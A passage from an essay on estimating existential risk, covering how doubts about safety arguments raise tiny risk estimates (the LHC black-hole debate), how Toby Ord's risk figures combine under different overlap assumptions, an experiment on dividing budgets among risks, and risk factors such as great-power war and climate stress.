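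This correction also had problems. Part of it relied on the Earth having formed late in the history of the universe, which would be surprising if catastrophes were common. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that most such catastrophes can only destroy a planet after it forms, so when the Earth formed is no evidence of how common they are. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and used the Earth's age only for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that could also happen before a planet forms. They kept the factor of a thousand, although Kent had objected that on conservative assumptions it could be as low as ten, which would make their limit a hundred times weaker.

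*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the arguments about black holes at the CERN laboratory's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed repeatedly. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but by 2001 two teams had shown that the LHC might. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. The next year a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

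The result was a paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, which has three layers of argument:

- Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost instantly, according to several independent derivations and basic quantum principles.
- If they didn't, most would start with an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago, and both are still here. The danger therefore requires black holes that lose their charge without evaporating, although both processes follow from similar quantum principles.
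- If such black holes existed anyway, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth within the Sun's lifetime or fast enough to have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

One bad step can ruin the result of the RHIC argument, whereas this argument fails only if all three layers do. If each layer had an independent one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The layers are not fully independent, since the same two people wrote them and the third relies on theory as well as observation.

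Ord and colleagues praised this structure but still thought the safety case incomplete. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster then has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, P(X|not A) has to be below 0.15 percent:

0.00000015 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.0015

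They saw no good reason to be confident that the risk was so low, and wanted further work before anyone treated the safety report as final. One co-author later explained on Wikipedia's *Talk:Safety of high-energy particle collision experiments* that they were criticising the risk assessment, not arguing that there was a relevant risk.

The ceiling depends heavily on the inputs. If the three layers bring the chance of failure down to one in a million, the ceiling rises to 15 percent. But an allowance of 1,000 deaths is generous. Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths for RHIC, and a limit of ten would lower the ceiling to 0.0015 percent. Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population. But people who buy insurance treat a small chance of a large loss as at least as bad as the average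 loss, and Kent applies the same principle to lives.

### Objections

Doubt about an argument will almost always raise a very low estimate of risk. If the estimate is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so practically any value of P(X|not A) will be higher. By the same reasoning, doubt will almost always lower an estimate that is extremely close to 100 percent. An estimate of 50 percent could move in either direction.

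Since no argument is ever certain, some doubt will always remain. Ord and colleagues accept this, but a second, independent argument reduces it, and what remains is tolerable once P(X|not A) × P(not A) is small enough for the stakes. They also concede that their own paper may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it is, and that the experts' one in a billion should stand. The estimate is still a hundred times the experts' figure:

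0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001

A more troubling objection is that the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would end the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel out. Schneier (2009) posted the paper's abstract on his blog in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, and an unconvinced reader named Rob Adams responded by imagining a "pencilet", which turns all matter into pencil when it hits the ground. If physicists have a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong about pencilets, and pencilets have a 10 percent chance of being real in that case, dropping one causes 60,000 expected deaths.

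The parody depends entirely on the 10 percent figure, which nobody has any reason to believe. Johnson makes a similar point about physicists who joked that quantum mechanics gives the LHC a tiny chance of producing dragons. That chance applies to any activity, whereas the critics were worried about black holes that the LHC in particular might make, according to published theories. Still, another of Schneier's readers, Randall, noted that cancelling the LHC could also be fatal if humanity one day needed the physics it would have discovered.

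Adams's 10 percent points to the hardest problem, which is that nobody knows P(X|not A). A reader called JP thought it "nearly impossible to determine", and Ord and colleagues say much the same. In their original example, with a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the answer depends almost entirely on this number:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Corrected estimate (experts' figure: 1 in a billion) |
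|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Randall explained why P(X|not A), the probability of the event if the argument is flawed, can be very low. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, and he publishes a paper proving that no pink unicorn will impale him, he does not face a one in 10,000 chance of impalement. A flaw would invalidate his proof, but he would still have all his other reasons for not expecting unicorns. P(X|not A) is therefore roughly the probability a person would give X after setting the argument aside and keeping everything else they know, so they again face the problem of choosing a prior. It also depends on the flaw, since correcting a rounding error rarely shows that an experiment thought to be safe is dangerous.

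Physicists have mostly defended the safety of the collider instead of estimating this number. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, concluded from the survival of stars and planets that such collisions "cannot be dangerous". According to Johnson, CERN told its officials to call the probability zero, not very small. A Physics World columnist attacked appeals to "unknown unknowns" in general, because people could use them to ban mobile phones or vaccines. This objection is a fair warning against assuming a high P(X|not A) without evidence, but it doesn't justify assuming a negligible one.

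The history of the black-hole debate gives the physicists some support. Each time critics undermined a safety argument, further work reached the same conclusion with a different argument. This suggests that a flaw in a safety argument seldom means real danger, but a handful of cases is too few to establish that it means danger less than 0.15 percent of the time.

### Where the correction matters in Ord's table

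The correction makes little difference to a high estimate. Suppose that Ord's argument about AI has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be only 1 percent if it were. His estimate of one in ten would fall to 9.1 percent. Even a 50 percent chance of a flaw could not reduce it below 5 percent. But his estimate of one in a billion for stellar explosions would rise to one in a million under the assumptions of the original example, unless he has already allowed for errors in the astronomy.

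Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for climate change consists mostly of this kind of correction. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no way for warming to cause extinction or a permanent collapse. Even models with about 20°C of warming left large areas habitable. He said his figure came mainly from the possibility that "our models aren't sufficiently good". In the formula, P(X|A) is close to zero, and nearly all the risk comes from the second term.

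Ord had hoped to rule out the worst climate scenarios. A paper in *Nature* argued that no amount of carbon dioxide could make the oceans boil away, as they may have done on Venus, but he did not think a single paper could settle the matter. Scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which might add 40°C. The Earth has been much hotter before, but the continents were arranged differently then, and the record is too coarse to show whether the climate ever warmed as quickly as it is warming now.

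Ord did not divide the one in 1,000 into parts. He did tell Fitch, who interviewed him about the book, that nobody could be more than "maybe 99 percent sure" that humanity would survive very severe warming. Combined with a 10 percent chance of such warming, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 1 percent chance of not surviving it gives his estimate:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Ord uses nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, to defend counting a risk that has no known mechanism. Scientists did not identify this effect until the early 1980s, almost forty years after the first atomic bombs, but he thinks people were already right to fear that nuclear war might end humanity. The example shows that experts can overlook an important effect for decades. It is weaker support for an existential risk, since Ord said in his 2024 talk that there was still no known scientific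 pathway from nuclear war with existing arsenals to extinction.

Climate scientists now give a narrower range for warming. This lowers the estimated climate risk from extreme heat more than the estimated risk from effects that nobody has thought of.

### Making an argument less likely to fail

Ord and colleagues recommend choosing methods that make testable predictions. If a model of a rare disaster also predicts how often smaller ones should occur, researchers can check that prediction against the record of past events. They can do this with asteroid models, but not with a collider that would either destroy the Earth or do no damage, because there would be no smaller disasters to count.

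Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg think independent replication is the most effective remedy. Other people need to repeat the calculations, and other theories and models need to lead to the same answer. A second physicist who checked Kelvin's arithmetic for the age of the Earth would have found no mistake, but a method that did not depend on the flow of heat could have exposed the error in his estimate.

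Ord and colleagues also suggest using opposing teams. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, a red team tries to show that the danger is real, and the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. This counters people's tendency to find the answer they expect, which affects protesters as well as scientists. They believe such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

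CERN's review fell short of this standard. Four of the five members of its 2008 safety group worked at the laboratory, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the black-hole paper on which the group relied. Another, John Ellis, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion" because he thought the evidence from cosmic rays had already settled the matter. A proper red team would have been hard to recruit, since about half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. Kent proposed that the debate should include experts with no stake in the experiment, and that everyone should agree on an acceptable level of risk well before anyone calculates the actual risk.

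## How to combine risks and measure what makes them worse

Combining the estimates for individual risks requires a judgement about how much the risks overlap. Across 1,000 possible versions of the next century, Ord's figures imply that AI would destroy humanity's potential in 100 and an engineered pandemic would do so in about 33. Together, they would destroy it in 100 versions if all 33 were among the 100, and in about 133 if none were. If the risks were independent, so that neither made the other more or less likely, about three of the 33 would fall among the 100, and the total would be about 130.

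### Three totals from one table

The same assumptions, applied to every row of Ord's table, give three totals:

| Assumption | Formula | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | the largest single risk | 10% |
| Independence | 1 minus the product of the chances of surviving each risk | about 18% |
| No overlap | the sum of the risks | about 19% |

The calculation for independence is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 ≈ 0.178

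The first four factors are the chances of surviving AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and "other" anthropogenic risks. The last factor is the chance of surviving all the smaller risks combined.

Ord guesses that the risks are, on balance, positively correlated. A world that cooperates badly would probably handle both AI and engineered diseases badly, so the dangers would cluster in the same futures and the total risk would be somewhat below the 17.8 percent that independent risks would give. That figure is about one in 5.6, which already rounds to one in six, and some overlap brings the total closer to one in six.

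Risks must overlap a lot before the total changes much. Suppose humanity has an even chance of cooperating well, which halves every risk in the table, or badly, which raises every risk by half. The total falls only to 17.6 percent. For it to fall to almost exactly one in six, every risk would have to be zero if humanity cooperates well and double the table's figure if it cooperates badly.

The AI estimate matters far more. Assuming the risks are independent, the total is 36 percent if the AI estimate is three times too low and 12 percent if it is three times too high. *Critical review of The Precipice* quotes Ord as saying that the total is very sensitive to the top few risks, which are among the least well understood.

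### What removing one risk achieves

In Appendix D of the book, Ord shows that large risks can matter even more than their size suggests. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, one of 90 percent and one of 10 percent, for a total risk of 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91 percent. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by only one percentage point, to 90 percent, because the larger one would probably have destroyed humanity anyway. Removing the larger risk lowers the total by 81 points, to 10 percent. The larger risk is nine times the size of the smaller, but removing it reduces the total risk by 81 times as much.

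If two independent risks have probabilities p and q, removing the first lowers the total risk by p × (1 − q), and removing the second lowers it by q × (1 − p). The ratio of these reductions equals the ratio of the two risks' odds. For example, removing a 90% risk (odds of 9 to 1) lowers the total 81 times as much as removing a 10% risk (odds of 1 to 9).

At the levels in Ord's table, the effect is small. If the risks are independent, removing the 10 percent risk from AI lowers the total risk from 17.8 to 8.7 percent, or about nine percentage points. Removing the 0.1 percent risk from nuclear war lowers it by 0.08 points. Removing the AI risk therefore lowers the total 111 times as much, although the risk is 100 times as large.

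Correlation could matter more here than it does for the total. If the risks overlapped completely, removing AI would lower the total from 10 to 3.3 percent, and removing any other single risk would leave the total unchanged.

### How people divide a budget

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested whether people allow for the effect in Appendix D. They asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and to divide $100 million among three independent risks. Each task gave the probability of each disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. The researchers wrote 120 tasks and gave each person six. They recruited about 3,600 people across two experiments and analysed the answers of the 2,072 who finished and passed a check question.

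The best way to divide a budget among risks depends on two numbers for each risk: the chance s of surviving it without any spending, and the amount a that the whole budget would add to that chance. The money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of s to a. Spending raises the chance of surviving that risk, and so raises the ratio. Once the ratio equals the next lowest, the two risks should share the money so that their ratios stay equal.

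Suppose that people have a 20 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 60 percent chance of surviving another, and that the budget would raise either chance by 30 percentage points. Spending everything on the worse risk gives a 30 percent chance of surviving both (0.5 × 0.6). An even split gives 26 percent, and spending everything on the milder risk gives 18 percent.

In the first experiment, the 783 participants divided the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that responded well to spending, but they gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a formula with separate weights for the chance of survival and the response to spending. Those weights were 3.63 and 2.98 when the formula was fitted to the best allocations, and 0.97 and 2.39 when it was fitted to the participants' allocations.

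Rewording the tasks did not help. In the second experiment, one group saw chances of survival instead of chances of disaster. Another group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance, which nearly gave them the answer. Both groups chose much as people had in the first experiment, and the fitted weight on survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59 percent of those who saw it failed the check question, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with the amount by which it would reduce total existential risk, so that nobody has to compare projects one by one.

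When Elga posted the paper on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, a reader named Vasco objected that its risks were unrealistically high. The paper's illustration gave three disasters probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, leaving less than a 0.1 percent chance of surviving all three. If every risk is at most about 10 percent, the reductions almost add up, and the money should go wherever it reduces risk the most. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when risks are this low. If people have a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth 10 percent more than the same increase in the second. If the chances are 80 and 99 percent, it is worth about 24 percent more.

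The mistake would matter little to someone who accepts Ord's table. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point is worth about 11 percent more than cutting the nuclear risk by the same amount, a trivial difference when either estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. The mistake would matter more to someone who puts the AI risk at 50 percent, because a point off that risk would be worth twice as much as a point off the nuclear risk. The experiment's designers tested members of the public, not officials, and assumed that the last million dollars does as much good as the first, which they consider unrealistic.

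### Risk factors and security factors

Dividing the total by cause leaves out conditions that make several causes worse. Ord calls such a condition an existential risk factor. It raises total existential risk, whether or not it could destroy humanity's potential by itself. If X is an existential catastrophe and F is the factor, then:

Contribution of F = P(X | F at its present level) − P(X | F at its minimum)

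A security factor lowers the total as it grows, so the useful comparison is with its maximum:

Possible gain from S = P(X | S at its present level) − P(X | S at its maximum)

These differences are in percentage points of existential risk, the same unit as the table. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this allows a fair comparison between causes such as world peace and asteroids. He thought effective altruists tended to see only the person researching asteroids as a fellow effective altruist.

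Great-power war is his main example. He imagined pressing a button that ruled out any such war for the next century, and guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear:

1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60 ≈ 1.7 percentage points

That is more than 150 times his estimate for all natural risks combined. It is also about 17 times his estimate for nuclear war, which he builds from a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century and a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Most of the contribution must therefore come through dangers other than nuclear war. Ord expects that countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons without the threat of great-power war. He reminded Fitch that scientists developed the atomic bomb during a great-power war, and that friction between great powers then drove the Cold War nuclear build-up.

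poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, reached a similar figure by estimating separate paths to disaster. The result was a 1 to 2 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from great-power war before 2100. Some of these paths run through nuclear weapons or weapons that nobody has invented yet, and others through a war that leaves the survivors too weak to withstand the next disaster.

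The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The model leaves out the effects of tension that never leads to war, which are a large part of what Ord has in mind. poppinfresh was unsure whether those effects are harmful on balance, because rivals develop defences as well as weapons, and countries with different policies are less likely to all make the same mistake. poppinfresh also cites Ord's book and warns that some of the post's probabilities could change by a factor of ten.

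Climate change is both a risk and a risk factor. Ord puts its direct risk at 0.1 percent and its contribution as a factor at between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. As a factor, he is thinking more about governments spending the century arguing over who should cut emissions, which leaves them less able to deal with anything else, than about heat or hunger. He suggested that this stress might raise the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by a tenth. If it does, removing it would lower the total risk, calculated as if the risks were independent, by about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the top of his range.

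### Why factors do not add up

The contributions of risk factors overlap with one another and with the rows of the table. Ord's one-in-six total already includes the 1.7 percentage points for great-power war, mostly in the rows for AI and engineered pandemics, so adding them would count them twice.

The contributions of individual factors also don't have to add up to the total risk. Suppose that the only route to catastrophe is an AI arms race, which will happen only if climate change causes tension and the great powers are also close to war. Removing either condition eliminates the whole risk, so each contributes 100 percent of it, and their contributions add up to twice the total. Now suppose that either condition is enough to start the race and that both are certain to arise. Removing just one doesn't reduce the risk, so each contributes zero, even though removing both would eliminate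 the risk. The definition measures the effect of changing one factor while everything else stays the same. The combined effect of changing several factors has to be estimated separately.

### Double catastrophes

Ord is sceptical of the view that two disasters at once, such as a pandemic in a world already weakened by extreme warming, are more worrying than any single disaster. His reason is that small probabilities shrink quickly when multiplied. If two independent disasters each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000.

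He gave Wiblin and colleagues a rough example with a one in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would then make some other risk ten times as large. Applied to his one in 10,000 for natural pandemics, the added risk is tiny:

0.05 × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.000045

That is about one in 22,000. But the result depends on which risk the warming makes worse. If it only doubled the one in ten risk from AI, it would add half a percentage point, more than a hundred times as much. Arden Koehler also concluded in the interview that a risk factor does most of its harm by increasing risks that are already large.

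Ord's multiplication also assumes that the disasters are independent, and he accepted that a strong enough correlation would change the answer. If the first disaster has a one in 100 chance and makes the second 50 percent likely, the chance of both is one in 200. The EA Forum's entry on compound existential risk gives the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. It could happen only because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on a runway they would normally have kept clear. Multiplying the usual chance of an attack by the usual chance of a collision would have badly underestimated the danger.

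Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, points out that extinctions of other animals often have several causes, and describes three ways this could happen to humans. Several pressures could each reduce the population, one event could make another possible, or extinction could require two events together. Neither event has to be existential by itself, or even rare. poppinfresh estimates a 10 percent chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War before 2100. If such a war raised the risk of a later existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, it would add one percentage point to the total risk. Ord's argument works well for pairs of rare disasters, but much less well for a fairly likely disaster that leaves people exposed to a large risk.

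According to Ord, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because they give more weight to indirect effects, such as its role as a risk factor and the possibility that civilisation collapses. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* makes the related criticism that effective altruists tend to pick out the most important hazards and look for neglected solutions to each. It calls for a wider range of methods.

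Rob Wiblin suspected that people find such stories convincing because added detail makes them vivid, even though it also makes them less likely to be true. Ord thought this might be right but was wary of winning arguments by accusing people of bias. He admitted that few people had challenged his own figures and invited others to work out the most frightening combinations they could.

His figures would need to change only slightly to fit the Cambridge view. If climate stress raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a sixth instead of a tenth, it would be as large a factor as great-power war. The available evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish between those two fractions.

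### From the size of a factor to a choice of work

Ord called the idea of risk factors "a dangerous observation". Better education, for example, is probably a security factor, so someone who already wanted to work on education could describe it as work on existential risk. He feared people would drift into popular causes and neglect the specific dangers that few others work on. Even a very large factor can be a poor choice to work on if so many things affect it that one person's contribution will be small, or if nobody can find a targeted way to change it.

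The same gap between the size of a problem and the value of working on it affects the main table. In chapter 6, Ord proposes that the world divide its resources among risks in proportion to their share of the total, when the risks are equally tractable (equally easy to reduce with extra effort) or nobody knows which is more tractable. By this rule, AI would get about 53 percent of all spending on existential risk and nuclear war about half a percent. Ord credits the rule to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt but does not derive it. The rule is correct if each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of that risk, but not if returns stay constant, as in the experiment by Elga and colleagues, where a small enough budget should go entirely to one risk.

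The assumption of equal tractability is also doubtful. Scientists understand how diseases spread, and much of the remaining work on pandemics is engineering and regulation, whereas researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Ord thinks AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but pandemics should still get the larger budget if doubling spending on them would remove a fraction of their risk more than three times as large as the fraction of AI risk removed by doubling spending on AI. He gives no estimates of tractability that would settle this.

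Ord offers further considerations, such as how soon a risk could strike and whether it would come without warning. One reader could put AI first because it has the highest probability and may allow no second chance. Another could choose nuclear war because it could happen tomorrow and would leave the survivors more vulnerable to everything else. Using Ord's definition of a risk factor, the second reader can express that vulnerability in percentage points and add it to the direct risk from nuclear war. But Ord has no similar way to convert urgency or lack of warning into percentage points, so both readers can accept every number in his table and still disagree about what to do first.
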